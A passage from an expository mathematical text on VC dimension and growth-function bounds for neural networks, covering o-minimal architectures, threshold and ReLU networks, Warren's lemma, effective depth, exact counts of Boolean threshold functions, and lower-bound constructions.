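The same area of logic provides a general condition for feedforward networks, in which values pass from input to output without loops. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample Complexity* (Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) proves that every fixed feedforward architecture has finite VC dimension if all its operations are definable in one o-minimal structure, even if the weights are arbitrarily large.

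A structure's basic operations are addition, multiplication and comparison of real numbers, possibly with further functions such as the exponential. A set is definable if a finite formula describes it using these operations, real constants, and the logical expressions "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". A function is definable if its graph is. The structure is o-minimal if every definable set of real numbers consists of finitely many points and intervals.

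This condition holds with arithmetic and comparison alone, and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that it still holds when the exponential function is added. It fails with the unrestricted sine, because sin x = 0 has infinitely many isolated solutions, but it holds when the sine is restricted to a bounded interval.

The condition matters because it limits oscillation. Suppose the input is a single number and the region labelled −1 never has more than K separate pieces, whatever the weights. Then the family cannot shatter 2K + 1 points, because labelling them alternately, starting and ending with −1, would take K + 1 pieces. The VC dimension is therefore at most 2K. This bound does not apply to the sine family, which has no such K.

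With several inputs, the argument counts cells in weight space, as for a single threshold unit. The surfaces between the cells can now be curved, but if the network is definable and has W weights and biases, there is a constant C such that

N ≤ C·m^W

for every domain of m points. Since 2^m eventually exceeds C·m^W, the family cannot shatter arbitrarily large sets. Filmus and colleagues credit this exponent to a general theorem by Johnson and Laskowski, and Usvyatsov notes that Karpinski and Macintyre had obtained it earlier for the real numbers. For networks whose VC dimension is much larger than W, this bound grows more slowly than the lemma's.

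Usvyatsov had already applied these results to networks with definable activation functions. Kratsios and colleagues check that the components of modern architectures, including convolution, pooling, normalisation and attention, are also definable. Attention, the central operation of transformers, is definable because it computes weighted averages whose weights come from exponentials and division. Transformers often use sines to encode each input's position, but when the frequencies and the number of positions are fixed, their values are a finite list of constants. If training can change the frequencies, they must stay within a bounded range for the encoding to be definable.

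The theorem covers transformers with a fixed sequence length. When the inputs are sequences of tokens (words or parts of words) from a finite vocabulary, the result is trivial because there are only finitely many sequences of a given length. The result is informative when the inputs are vectors of real numbers, such as the brightness values of image patches.

The theorem does not cover networks that run a loop for an unlimited number of steps. For example, suppose a network starts from a trainable number z between 0 and 1. At each step it replaces z with 2z if z is at most 1/2 and with 2 − 2z otherwise, which takes two ReLU units. The input is the number of steps k, and the output is +1 if z is above 1/2 after k steps. Every number strictly between 0 and 1 has one predecessor below 1/2 and one above it, so for any sequence of labels we can work backwards from the last step to find a starting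 value that produces it. The network therefore shatters {1, 2, …, m} for every m with only one trainable number. Kratsios and colleagues can include recurrent networks only up to a fixed number of steps.

The theorem also gives no usable value for C, so it gives no numerical bound on the VC dimension. Filmus and colleagues attribute this to Wilkie's proof for the exponential function, which is not constructive. Explicit constants are available for more restricted formulas. If a network uses only polynomials and comparisons, as ReLU networks do, classical results on the signs of polynomials bound the number of cells explicitly in terms of the number of weights, the number of polynomials and their degrees.

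## How many functions can a network with hidden layers compute?

In a network with hidden layers, the values that reach a unit depend on the weights of the units before it. This makes the cells in weight space harder to count, but we can still bound N explicitly. For threshold units, the bound follows from the count for a single unit, because each hidden unit outputs only one of two values. ReLU units output real numbers, so we have to count the regions between curved surfaces in weight space.

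### Threshold networks: one unit at a time

Put the units in an order in which each one receives values only from the network's inputs and from earlier units. On a domain of m points, the first unit produces at most Π₁(m) labellings, where Π₁ is its own growth function. Choosing one of these labellings fixes the value that the unit passes on at every point. The second unit then receives a fixed list of at most m different patterns, which it can label in at most Π₂(m) ways. Continuing in this way up to the output unit gives, for a network of U units,

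N ≤ Π₁(m) × Π₂(m) × … × Π_U(m).

In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (1989), Baum and Haussler proved this bound for all units with two possible outputs, including units that test whether a point lies inside a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) divides the argument into a product rule for units in the same layer and a composition rule for successive layers.

The small network that computes intervals on a line has two threshold units in the first layer and a trainable output unit. Each first-layer unit can label m points in 2m ways. The two units' switches divide the line into at most three stretches, so at most three patterns reach the output unit, which can label them in at most eight ways. The bound is therefore 2m × 2m × 8 = 32m², or 320,000 for 100 points. The network actually produces the m² − m + 2 labellings with at most two switches, or 9,902 for 100 points.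 The bound is larger because it counts every combination of hidden labellings separately, even when several lead to the same output.

For a formula in terms of W, suppose that unit j has wⱼ weights and biases. Its VC dimension is wⱼ, so the Sauer-Shelah lemma bounds its growth function by (em/wⱼ)^wⱼ. For a given total W, the product of these bounds is largest when every unit has the same number of weights. This gives Baum and Haussler's bound

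N ≤ (eUm/W)^W for m > W.

At m = 2W log₂(eU) the right-hand side is smaller than 2^m, so the VC dimension is less than 2W log₂(eU). Since U is at most W, the VC dimension is at most of order W log W. In *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension*, Maass (1994) credits Cover with first proving this bound in 1964, and shows that some networks with two hidden layers reach this order.

The rest of this section uses as its example a fully connected network with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 30 units each and one output unit. Its layers have 30 × 21 = 630, 30 × 31 = 930 and 31 weights and biases, so W = 1,591. The domain has a million points. We give each bound as a base-2 logarithm, in bits, so the number of all possible labellings, 2^1,000,000, is 1,000,000 bits.

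Suppose first that all 61 units are threshold units. The exact formula for a single unit gives about 339 bits for each unit in the first layer and 491 bits for each of the other 31 units, for a total of about 25,400 bits. Baum and Haussler's formula gives 26,500 bits, only about 4% more. Their bound on the VC dimension is about 23,500.

Neither formula includes the number of layers, so rearranging the units into more layers changes the bound only by changing how many weights each unit has.

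### Connections that training can remove

Baum and Haussler also considered training methods that set as many weights as possible to zero. Suppose the original network has E′ connections, and training may keep any E of them, leading into at most U units. Let W = E + U. We have to count the possible choices of connections and units as well as the labellings for each choice. Together they give

N ≤ (E′Uem/W)^W.

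Choosing which connections to keep therefore adds a factor inside the parentheses, but only the remaining weights count toward the exponent. The example network has 1,530 connections. If training keeps at most 153 of them, the bound falls from 26,500 bits to about 6,450, even though the choice of which to keep can depend on the data.

### A gap in a proof for one hidden layer

In their 2017 paper, Kůrková and Sanguineti bound the count for n hidden threshold units and an output unit without a bias. Their Theorem 5.1 states that

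N ≤ 2 × the sum of C(nm − 1, k) over k from 0 to n(d + 2) − 1.

The proof counts the cells between hyperplanes where a hidden unit switches or an output weight is zero. It omits the surfaces where the weighted sum of the hidden signs is zero, although the output also switches there. The product argument avoids this omission because it treats the output unit as another threshold unit and so includes these switches.

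For example, suppose three hidden units output +1, −1 and −1, and the output weights are 3, 1 and 1. The weighted sum is 1. Lowering the first weight from 3 to 1 changes the sum to −1 and flips the label, although no hidden unit's output has changed and no weight has changed sign.

The product argument gives R(m, d + 1)^n × R(m, n), where R is the number of cells for a single unit. For large m, this grows like m^(nd + n − 1), while the theorem's formula grows faster, like m^(nd + 2n − 1). The stated inequality is therefore true on large domains, although the proof does not establish it. With 50 inputs, 100 hidden units and a million points, the product gives about 79,800 bits and the theorem about 81,500.

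### Counting the signs of polynomials

The product argument fails for ReLU units. A small change in a hidden unit's weights changes its output, so the next unit can receive infinitely many different lists of patterns. We therefore return to weight space and examine how the network's output depends on the weights for a fixed data point.

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and Pseudodimension Bounds for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example with one input x, two hidden ReLU units and no biases. The hidden units have weights w₁ and w₂, and the output unit multiplies their outputs by w₃ and w₄ and adds the results. The network's output is (w₁w₃ + w₂w₄)x if w₁x and w₂x are both positive, w₁w₃x if only w₁x is positive, w₂w₄x if only w₂x is positive, and 0 if neither is positive. The output is a polynomial in the weights as long as no hidden unit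 switches on or off. When both units are on, the label changes on the curved surface w₁w₃ + w₂w₄ = 0.

The number of labellings now depends on how many combinations of signs a set of polynomials can have. For polynomials in one variable, the number of combinations is easy to bound. M nonzero polynomials of degree D have at most MD zeros in total. These zeros cut the line into at most MD + 1 intervals, and no polynomial changes sign inside an interval.

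Warren (1968), in *Lower bounds for approximation by nonlinear manifolds*, found a bound for several variables. Bartlett and colleagues use a slightly sharper version. For M polynomials of degree at most D in W variables, with W ≤ M, the number of different sign patterns is at most

2(2eMD/W)^W.

A sign pattern records whether each polynomial is positive. The lemma's bound on the number of patterns holds however large the values of the variables are. The bound is a power whose exponent is the number of variables, and the number of polynomials and their degree appear only in the base. Without the lemma, we might expect 2^M patterns.

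For flat surfaces, we can compare the lemma with the exact count. A threshold unit with two inputs has W = 3, and 100 data points give M = 100 polynomials of degree 1. The lemma gives about 11.9 million patterns (23.5 bits), while the exact maximum is 9,902 (13.3 bits). The lemma is much less precise for flat surfaces, but it also covers curved ones.

### Refining the partition layer by layer

We can now divide weight space, one layer at a time, into regions within which each hidden unit stays on or stays off at each data point. Let kᵢ be the number of units in layer i, and let Wᵢ be the total number of weights and biases in layers 1 to i.

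In the first layer, each unit's total at a data point is linear in the weights, so the k₁ units and m data points give k₁m polynomials of degree 1 in W₁ variables. By Warren's lemma, these polynomials have at most 2(2ek₁m/W₁)^W₁ sign patterns. Each pattern defines a region of weight space in which every unit's on/off state at every data point is fixed.

Inside one of these regions, every first-layer output is either zero or linear in the weights. A second-layer unit multiplies these outputs by its own weights, so its total is a polynomial of degree at most 2 in the W₂ variables of the first two layers. The signs of these k₂m polynomials divide the region into at most 2(2e × 2k₂m/W₂)^W₂ smaller regions, and no second-layer unit switches within any of them.

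Each further layer raises the degree by at most 1 and divides every region again. In the last layer there is only one unit, and the signs of its m totals are the labels themselves. Multiplying the numbers for all the layers gives the layerwise product bound for ReLU networks:

N ≤ the product over i from 1 to L of 2(2e·i·kᵢ·m/Wᵢ)^Wᵢ.

It holds when m is at least W₁ + … + W_L. The network may also have connections that skip layers, as long as no connection leads backwards.

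The full theorem of Bartlett and colleagues covers any activation function that consists of p + 1 polynomial pieces of degree at most δ. A unit can now switch at p different values, so each layer produces p times as many polynomials. Their degree in layer i is at most 1 + (i − 1)δ^(i−1). For δ ≥ 1, the bound becomes

N ≤ the product over i from 1 to L of 2(2e·p·kᵢ·m·(1 + (i − 1)δ^(i−1))/Wᵢ)^Wᵢ.

ReLU units have p = 1 and δ = 1. The ramp function, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and is flat on both sides, has p = 2 and δ = 1. Squaring the output of a ReLU unit gives p = 1 and δ = 2.

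For threshold units, δ = 0 and the theorem's exponent is different, because Wᵢ counts only the weights of layer i. Once we know which hidden units are on, their outputs are constants, so the next layer's totals depend only on that layer's own weights. In a ReLU network, the weights of earlier layers still affect the values in later layers even when we know which units are on, so Wᵢ includes those weights too.

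The same proof works for networks that reuse weights. A convolutional network applies one set of weights at many positions of an image, and a group convolutional network also applies it under other transformations, such as rotations. *On the VC dimension of deep group convolutional neural networks* (2024) counts the polynomials for a unit that has one value for each of r transformations. These r values multiply the number of polynomials in a layer by r but add no variables, because they share the same weights. With r = 1,000, each factor in the product grows by about ten bits for every weight in its exponent. If each copy had its own weights, the exponent would be about a thousand times larger.

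### Effective depth

The sum of the exponents W₁ + … + W_L largely determines the size of the ReLU bound. Bartlett and colleagues divide this sum by W and call the result the effective depth:

L̄ = (W₁ + … + W_L)/W.

A weight in layer i appears in the exponents of layers i to L, so it counts L − i + 1 times. The effective depth L̄ is the average of this count over all weights. In the example network, 630 weights count three times, 930 count twice and 31 count once. The total is 3,781 for 1,591 weights, so L̄ is about 2.38, compared with the network's three layers.

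The effective depth lies between 1 and L. It is close to 1 when nearly all weights are near the output and close to L when they are near the input. *Approximation of classifiers by deep perceptron networks* (Kůrková and Sanguineti, 2023) compares three arrangements of n units that all have the same number of weights.

| Units in each layer, from input to output | Layers L | Effective depth L̄ | L̄ for n = 100 |
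|---|---|---|---|
| n − 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 3 − 4/n | 2.96 |
| 2, n − 3, 1 | 3 | 2 + 1/n | 2.01 |
| n − 1, 1 | 2 | 2 − 1/n | 1.99 |

The second arrangement has three layers, but its effective depth is almost the same as the two-layer network's because its first layer has only two units.

For threshold networks L̄ is always 1, since each weight appears in only one exponent. We can see the difference by replacing the example's two hidden layers with one of 72 units, which gives nearly the same number of weights, 1,585. With threshold units, the product of single-unit counts is about 25,500 bits for one hidden layer and 25,400 for two. With ReLU units, the layerwise bound is about 47,400 bits for one hidden layer and 60,100 for two.

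Bartlett and colleagues take the theorem as a sign that weights near the input increase the VC dimension more than weights near the output do. An upper bound alone cannot establish this, but the networks they construct for their lower bounds also have most of their weights near the input.

### Simpler forms of the bound

The layerwise product requires the size of every layer. A shorter form uses the sum R = k₁ + 2k₂ + … + Lk_L. By the inequality between weighted arithmetic and geometric means, the product for a ReLU network is at most

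2^L × (2emR/(L̄W))^(L̄W).

Every unit has a bias, so the number of units is at most L̄W, and R is at most L times the number of units. L is also at most L̄W. These inequalities give the simplest form,

N ≤ (4eLm)^(L̄W).

Kůrková and Sanguineti's 2023 paper states a consequence of this bound for ReLU networks with base 4em, omitting the factor L. The paper's general formula gives 4eLm when δ = 1 and p = 1. The smaller base is still correct for many networks, because the intermediate form gives it directly whenever R is at most L̄W. This holds if every unit has at least L weights and biases. In the example network, R = 30 + 60 + 3 = 93, far below L̄W = 3,781.

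### The example in numbers

For the example with ReLU units and a million points, the layerwise bound has three factors.

| Layer i | Units kᵢ | Weights and biases in the layer | Exponent Wᵢ | Degree | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 630 | 630 | 1 | 11,300 |
| 2 | 30 | 930 | 1,560 | 2 | 27,600 |
| 3 | 1 | 31 | 1,591 | 3 | 21,200 |
| Total | 61 | 1,591 | 3,781 | | 60,100 |

The output layer has only 31 weights of its own but contributes more than a third of the total. Its exponent includes all 1,591 weights, because the output unit's weighted sum still depends on all of them when the hidden units no longer switch.

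We can compare this with the other bounds for the same network and domain.

| Upper bound on the count | Bits |
|---|---|
| All labellings of the domain | 1,000,000 |
| Simplest form, (4eLm)^(L̄W) | 94,400 |
| Intermediate form, with R = 93 | 64,400 |
| Layerwise product | 60,100 |
| Weights and biases stored in 32 bits each | 50,900 |

All four bounds below the first row are a small fraction of a million bits. The layerwise bound is about 0.06 bits per data point, so the network can compute only a tiny fraction of the labellings of this domain, even if its weights can take any values. The simplest form is more than 50% larger than the layerwise bound, mainly because it replaces the ratio R/(L̄W), which is about 1/41 here, with L = 3.

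The surfaces in the first layer are flat, so we can replace Warren's lemma there with the exact count for single threshold units. This lowers the first layer's contribution from 11,300 to about 10,200 bits and the total to 58,900. The exact count doesn't apply to the later layers because their surfaces are curved.

Storage in 32 bits gives the smallest bound in the table, 32 × 1,591 = 50,912 bits. The layerwise bound rises by 3,781 bits each time the number of points doubles, and it equals the storage bound at about 186,000 points. On smaller domains, the layerwise bound is lower, as long as it applies.

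If the hidden units squared their ReLU outputs, the theorem's degrees would be 1, 3 and 9 instead of 1, 2 and 3, and the bound would rise only to about 63,500 bits. The degree has a larger effect in deeper networks. In layer 10 it is at most 10 for ReLU units and 4,609 for squared ReLU units. The difference adds almost nine bits to the bound for every weight counted in that layer's exponent.

### Upper bounds on the VC dimension

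A bound on the count also bounds the VC dimension. For the example, the layerwise bound falls below 2^m at about 42,900 points and stays below it on larger domains, so the ReLU network cannot shatter any larger set. Bartlett and colleagues also derive a closed formula for networks with more than two units, which for ReLU units is

v ≤ L + L̄W log₂(4eR log₂(2eR)).

It gives about 49,700 for the example, somewhat more than solving for m directly.

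Converting a bound on the VC dimension back into a bound on the count loses much more. If we know only that v is at most 42,900, the simpler form of the Sauer-Shelah lemma, (em/v)^v, gives a bound of about 257,000 bits on a million points, over four times the layerwise bound. The lemma's bound grows like m to the power v, whereas the layerwise bound grows only like m to the power L̄W, where L̄W is 3,781 in this example. Bounding the growth function directly is therefore better when the architecture is known.

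The table below lists upper bounds on the VC dimension for three kinds of hidden unit. "Order" means the bound holds up to a constant factor when the number of pieces and their degree are fixed.

| Hidden units | Example | Order of the upper bound | Order in terms of W and the number of units U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant | Threshold | W log W | W log U |
| Piecewise linear | ReLU | WL log W | WU |
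| Piecewise polynomial, degree 2 or more | Squared ReLU | WL² + WL log W | WU |

For threshold units, the bound does not depend on depth. For ReLU units, it grows in proportion to depth because the weights of earlier layers appear repeatedly in the exponents. Units of higher degree add a second factor of L because the degree grows exponentially with the layer number, so its logarithm grows linearly. For piecewise linear units, we can replace L with L̄, which gives a better bound when most weights are near the output.

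*Almost Linear VC Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks* (Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir, 1998) is the source of the bound for higher degrees. It showed that the VC dimension grows like W log W when the number of layers is fixed, and like W² otherwise. The 2019 paper refined the 1998 paper's layer-by-layer proof.

*Tight Bounds for the VC-Dimension of Piecewise Polynomial Networks* (Sakurai, 1998) gave another bound in the same year. In the notation used here, its order is WL(L log δ + log(δpU/L)), where p is now the number of pieces. For piecewise linear units, δ = 1, so the first term is zero and the order is WL log(pU/L). The 2019 theorem has a similar order for these units, but it gives explicit constants and accounts for where the weights are.

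The bounds of order WU use a different argument that Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum developed in 1995. They express the network's label as a logical formula of polynomial inequalities in the inputs and weights. In the small ReLU network with four weights, the formula first tests whether w₁x and w₂x are positive and then tests the sign of the polynomial for that case. If a formula has s different inequalities of degree at most D, and W of its variables are weights, the VC dimension is at most 2W log₂(8eDs).

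A later unit's total is a different polynomial for each on/off pattern of the earlier units, so the number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of units. Bartlett and colleagues show that fewer than 2 × 3^U inequalities are enough for a ReLU network. Only the logarithm of this number enters the bound, so the result is of order WU.

For the example network, this method gives a bound of about 344,000, far above the 49,700 from the layerwise argument. The method is more useful for deep, narrow networks. If each layer has k units, U is about kL, so for units of degree 2 or more, WU is a better bound than WL² when L is much larger than k.

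## How close do the upper bounds come to the true number?

For a single threshold unit with binary inputs, the ratio of the true count to the upper bound tends to 1 as the number of inputs grows. For threshold networks with hidden layers, the known lower and upper bounds on the logarithm of the count match up to a constant factor. The same is true of the bounds on the VC dimension of ReLU networks of nearly any depth. On particular domains, the count can still be far smaller than the upper bound.

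### One threshold unit on all bit strings

Let the domain be all 2^d inputs whose d entries are 0 or 1, which are the corners of a cube. A labelling of these corners is a Boolean function of d bits. The general bound for m = 2^d points is R(2^d, d + 1). It would be exact if the corners were in general position, but they are not for d ≥ 3.

| Inputs d | Points 2^d | True count | Upper bound | True count as share of bound |
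|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 3 | 8 | 104 | 128 | 81% |
| 4 | 16 | 1,882 | 3,882 | 48% |
| 5 | 32 | 94,572 | 412,736 | 23% |
| 6 | 64 | 15,028,134 | 151,223,522 | 9.9% |
| 7 | 128 | 8,378,070,864 | 189,581,406,208 | 4.4% |
| 8 | 256 | about 1.76 × 10^13 | about 8.20 × 10^14 | 2.1% |
| 9 | 512 | about 1.44 × 10^17 | about 1.24 × 10^19 | 1.2% |

Saburo Muroga and colleagues enumerated these functions for up to six inputs in 1962 and for eight in 1970. OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, lists their papers.

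The shortfall of 24 for three inputs comes from twelve planes that each contain four corners of the cube, and each plane accounts for two of the missing labellings. Six of these planes contain the faces, and the other six cut the cube diagonally in rectangles. In weight space, the hyperplanes of the four corners on such a plane all meet in one line. Moving one of the corners slightly off the plane would open two new cells, one at each end of the line, where the four corners would have the two XOR patterns.

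The true count's share of the bound falls throughout the table, although it must eventually rise towards 100%. The gap is proportionally smaller when measured by capacity, the base-2 logarithm of the count. With nine inputs, the unit's capacity is 57.0 bits and the upper bound is 63.4 bits.

### Lower bounds since the 1960s

Several authors found the upper bound of roughly d² bits in the early 1960s, but lower bounds took much longer. Baldi and Vershynin give a short argument for half that amount. They split the input cube into two opposite faces, with the last input equal to 0 on the first and 1 on the second, and fix any labelling that the unit produces on the first face. The weight of the last input has no effect there, but it acts as an extra bias on the second face. As this weight increases, the labels of the 2^(d−1) points on the second face switch one at a time, after a tiny adjustment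 of the other weights if two would switch together. This gives 2^(d−1) + 1 labellings of the second face for each labelling of the first. Going from two inputs to three, it guarantees 14 × 5 = 70 of the 104 labellings. The dth input therefore adds at least d − 1 bits, so the capacity is at least d(d − 1)/2.

Muroga proved a lower bound of 0.33048d² bits, and Yajima and Ibaraki raised it to d(d − 1)/2 + 8 for d ≥ 6. In 1989 Yuri Zuev showed that the leading term is d² by proving a lower bound of d²(1 − 10/ln d) for sufficiently large d. This bound is positive only above about 22,000 inputs. Irmatov's *On the number of threshold functions* (1993) reduced the 10 to 7 and improved the lower bound on the count by a further factor. Jeff Kahn, János Komlós and Endre Szemerédi then proved a lower bound of d² − d log₂ d − O(d) bits, where O(d) is an error of at most a constant times d. This determines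 the capacity to within O(d) bits, but the count could still be smaller than the upper bound by a factor exponential in d.

Xie (2026), in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval*, closed this gap by proving that

N = 2 × C(2^d − 1, d) × (1 + O(d^−99)).

The main factor is the last and largest term of the upper bound, and the other terms become negligible as d grows. The proof works for any fixed exponent, not only 99. In bits, the capacity is d² − log₂(d!) + 1, with an error that tends to zero equally fast. For 100 inputs this gives about 9,476 bits, or 94 bits for each of the 101 weights and biases, nearly twice the 4,950 bits from the argument with two faces. Xie does not compute the constant in the error term, so the theorem does not guarantee how accurate the formula is at any particular d.

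### Counting intersections instead of cells

The lower bounds of Zuev and his successors count intersections of hyperplanes, which are easier to count than cells. For any one data point, the weight settings that make its total equal 1 form a d-dimensional slice of weight space. This slice passes through exactly half of the cells, because every cell has an opposite. The hyperplanes of the other 2^d − 1 points divide the slice.

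Any arrangement of hyperplanes has at least as many cells as distinct intersections. As in the recursion for R(m, D), each new hyperplane adds one cell for each piece into which the earlier hyperplanes cut it. By the same argument in one dimension lower, the new hyperplane has at least as many pieces as there are intersections inside it.

When the data points are in general position, each set of d hyperplanes in the slice meets at its own point, and there are C(2^d − 1, d) such sets. If nearly all sets also meet at different points when the data points are the corners of the cube, the slice has nearly C(2^d − 1, d) cells, and N is nearly 2C(2^d − 1, d). A set fails this condition if its hyperplanes do not meet at a single point or if another data point's hyperplane passes through the same point.

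We can express this condition in terms of vectors by writing the inputs as −1 and +1, which does not change the count, and putting a 1 in front of each point's coordinates. Another hyperplane passes through the intersection exactly when its vector lies in the span of the d chosen vectors, meaning that it is a weighted sum of them. We then need to show that d random sign vectors in d + 1 dimensions almost never have another sign vector in their span, apart from their own negatives.

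Andrew Odlyzko had proved such a result for up to n − 10n/ln n random sign vectors in n dimensions. Each vector short of n − 1 weakens the bound by about d bits, because it removes one free choice among 2^d points. This accounts for the term 10d²/ln d in Zuev's bound. Kahn, Komlós and Szemerédi reached n minus a constant, which leaves an error of O(d) bits. Xie reached n − 1, the largest number possible, since n random sign vectors usually span the whole space, which contains every sign vector.

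In the simplest failure, three of the chosen points are corners of a rectangle, so the fourth corner lies in their span. For three random corners x, y and z of the input cube, x + y − z is also a corner unless x and y agree in some coordinate where z differs. Each coordinate avoids this with probability 3/4, so d random points produce about 3 × C(d, 3) × (3/4)^d fourth corners on average. This number is 19 for nine inputs and falls below 1 only from 35 inputs, which suggests why the exact counts in the table show no sign of convergence. Gil Kalai, Nati Linial and Odlyzko conjectured that such rectangles account for nearly all failures when d is large. Xie's error term is weaker than this conjecture predicts.

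Xie supposes that the span of n − 1 random sign vectors contains an extra sign vector. These n vectors satisfy a linear relation with whole-number coefficients that have no common factor. With overwhelming probability, more than half of these coefficients are exponentially large. The order of the vectors is arbitrary, so a weighted average over all orders reduces the problem to cases where the extra vector's own coefficient is large. That coefficient must divide a certain greatest common divisor of determinants of the random matrix. Xie treats the small, intermediate and large prime factors of this divisor separately to show that it is rarely exponentially large.

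Irmatov had announced the same asymptotic formula in *Singularity of {±1}-matrices and asymptotics of the number of threshold functions* (2020), and announced the conjectured failure rate for spans in *On linear-combinatorial problems associated with subspaces spanned by {±1}-vectors* (2024). According to Xie, experts identified unresolved issues in the 2020 paper, and several remain in the 2024 paper. Xie does not see how either argument, as it stands, leads to its result.

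Xie also links to a ChatGPT conversation that contains a proof of a weaker form of the counting theorem, in which the ratio tends to 1 at an unspecified rate. A second conversation contains a proof of a conjecture of Kahn, Komlós and Szemerédi that, if r is at most n − 1, r random sign vectors in n dimensions are linearly dependent with probability close to r(r − 1)/2^n. When they are dependent, it is almost always because two of them are equal or opposite.

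Xie's theorem also determines how many labelled examples it takes, on average, to single out one threshold function from all others. *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (Anthony, 2026) shows that the smallest number needed equals the number of walls of the function's cell. The average over all threshold functions is between d + 1 and 2d, and Xie proved that it approaches 2d. Cover and Efron had found the same limit for points in general position. With 100 input variables, an average of about 200 well-chosen examples should therefore determine a threshold function's labels on all 2^100 inputs.

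### Units that compute polynomials

The same method works for a unit that takes the sign of a polynomial in its inputs. For inputs of 0 and 1, powers such as u² equal u, so a polynomial of degree k needs only the products of up to k different inputs. It has M = C(d, 0) + … + C(d, k) coefficients, and the upper bound is R(2^d, M).

In 1993 Michael Saks proved a lower bound of C(d, k + 1) bits, which is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of about k + 1 when the degree k is fixed and the number of inputs d is large. Baldi and Vershynin (2019), in *Polynomial threshold functions, hyperplane arrangements, and random tensors*, closed this gap for every fixed degree by showing that the capacity is approximately dM, or d bits for each of the M coefficients. For 100 inputs and degree 2, which gives 5,051 coefficients, Saks's bound is 161,700 bits and the upper bound is about 450,000 bits, or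 89 bits per coefficient.

Anthony (2026), in *Logarithmic asymptotics for polynomial threshold functions*, extended the result to all degrees, including those that grow with d. The relative gap between the capacity and the upper bound is at most a constant times (ln d)²/d. The number of bits per coefficient falls at high degrees because M is then a large fraction of the 2^d points. When d is large, a unit of degree d/2 or higher can produce almost all of the 2^(2^d) possible labellings.

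Anthony again counts sets of vectors whose span contains no other vector from the domain, but tests this condition using arithmetic modulo 2. Vectors independent modulo 2 are also independent over the real numbers, because an odd determinant cannot be zero. Working modulo 2 lets Anthony apply results on Reed-Muller codes, a family of error-correcting codes built from polynomials, to the count. The count itself, not only its logarithm, is proven to match the upper bound for degree 1 and for degrees of at least d/2.

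### Threshold networks

Baldi and Vershynin found a formula for fully connected threshold networks whose inputs are all strings of n₁ bits. Let n₂, n₃ and so on be the numbers of units in the successive layers, including the output layer. Up to a constant factor, the capacity is

the sum over k of min(n₁, …, n_k) × n_k × n_(k+1).

Each term is an upper bound on the combined capacity of the units in one layer. A layer of j threshold units can output at most 2^j patterns, and later layers cannot create more. The units in layer k + 1 therefore receive at most 2^min(n₁, …, n_k) patterns of n_k values each. A single unit has a capacity of at most min(n₁, …, n_k) × n_k bits on that many patterns, and the layer has n_(k+1) units. The sum is an upper bound without any extra factor if every layer before the output has at least four units. It is also a lower bound when multiplied by a small constant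 that does not depend on depth or width, provided that layer sizes do not grow too quickly.

In a network with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and one output, the hidden layer contributes 100 × 100 × 50 = 500,000 bits and the output unit contributes 50 × 50 × 1 = 2,500 bits. The total is 502,500 bits, which is close to 100 bits for each of the network's 5,101 weights and biases.

The lower bound requires different settings of the hidden units to produce different network outputs. Baldi and Vershynin achieve this with what they call multiplexing. Six of the 100 inputs serve as an address, enough to distinguish the 50 hidden units. Each hidden unit computes any chosen threshold function of the other 94 inputs when the address is its own, and outputs 0 otherwise. Large weights on the six address inputs let a single threshold unit do this. The output unit returns 1 if any hidden unit does. By trying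 every address, we can recover all 50 functions from the network's output, so its capacity is at least 50 times that of a unit with 94 inputs.

The elementary bound d(d − 1)/2 for a single unit gives 50 × 4,371 = 218,550 bits. Xie's formula gives about 417,600 bits, provided that it is already accurate for 94 inputs. Using the exact single-unit bounds tightens the upper bound to about 476,100 bits, which is only 14% above the estimate from Xie's formula.

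In deeper networks, a fixed layer can spread out its inputs so that later units can label them in more ways. Baldi and Vershynin combine this step with multiplexing and stack several such blocks.

The formula implies that depth reduces capacity when the number of units is fixed. If N₀ units, including the inputs, are divided equally into K layers, the capacity is of order N₀³/K². If the number of connections is fixed instead, the capacity is at most n₁ times that number, and it is within a constant factor of this maximum when every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input.

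### Packing labels into the digits of a weight

In ReLU networks, depth can increase the VC dimension. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, for suitable values of W and L, some ReLU network with at most W weights and biases and at most L layers has VC dimension at least a constant times WL log(W/L). The network stores many labels in the digits of a single weight, and later layers extract them.

The domain contains one point for each of the AB entries in a table with A rows and B columns. Each point has A + B coordinates, all 0 except for a 1 that marks its row and another that marks its column. Any labelling fills the table with binary digits, 1 for +1 and 0 for −1. The digits in each row form a binary fraction, which becomes the weight on the coordinate that marks that row. For example, a row with labels +−++ becomes 0.1011 in binary, or 0.6875. The first unit then outputs the fraction for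 the marked row.

The next layers extract the binary digits. Since 0.6875 is at least 1/2, the first digit is 1. Doubling the number and subtracting this digit leaves 0.375, which is below 1/2, so the second digit is 0. Doubling again gives 0.75, so the third digit is 1. Doubling 0.75 and subtracting 1 leaves 0.5, so the last digit is 1. The last layers select the digit for the marked column. The sine family, which has infinite VC dimension, also reads labels from the digits of one number, but a ReLU network needs more layers to extract later digits.

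Bartlett and colleagues improved an earlier version of this construction by extracting r digits at a time. Each step takes five layers and uses 2^r small subnetworks to find which of 2^r equal intervals contains the number. For 1,000 rows and 20 columns, the network shatters 20,000 points.

| Digits extracted at a time | Layers | Weights and biases | Shattered points per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
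| 1 | 103 | 1,642 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 28 | 2,332 | 8.6 |

With r equal to half of log₂(W/L), the number of rows can be proportional to W and the number of columns to L log(W/L). Their product, of order WL log(W/L), is the lower bound on the VC dimension. The upper bound is of order WL log W, so the two agree up to a constant factor unless L is nearly as large as W. When L is proportional to W, the upper bound of order WU matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, since U is at least L and can be of the same order. These results concern the best arrangement of W weights in L layers, so they give no lower bound for a particular architecture, such as the example with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 30 units.

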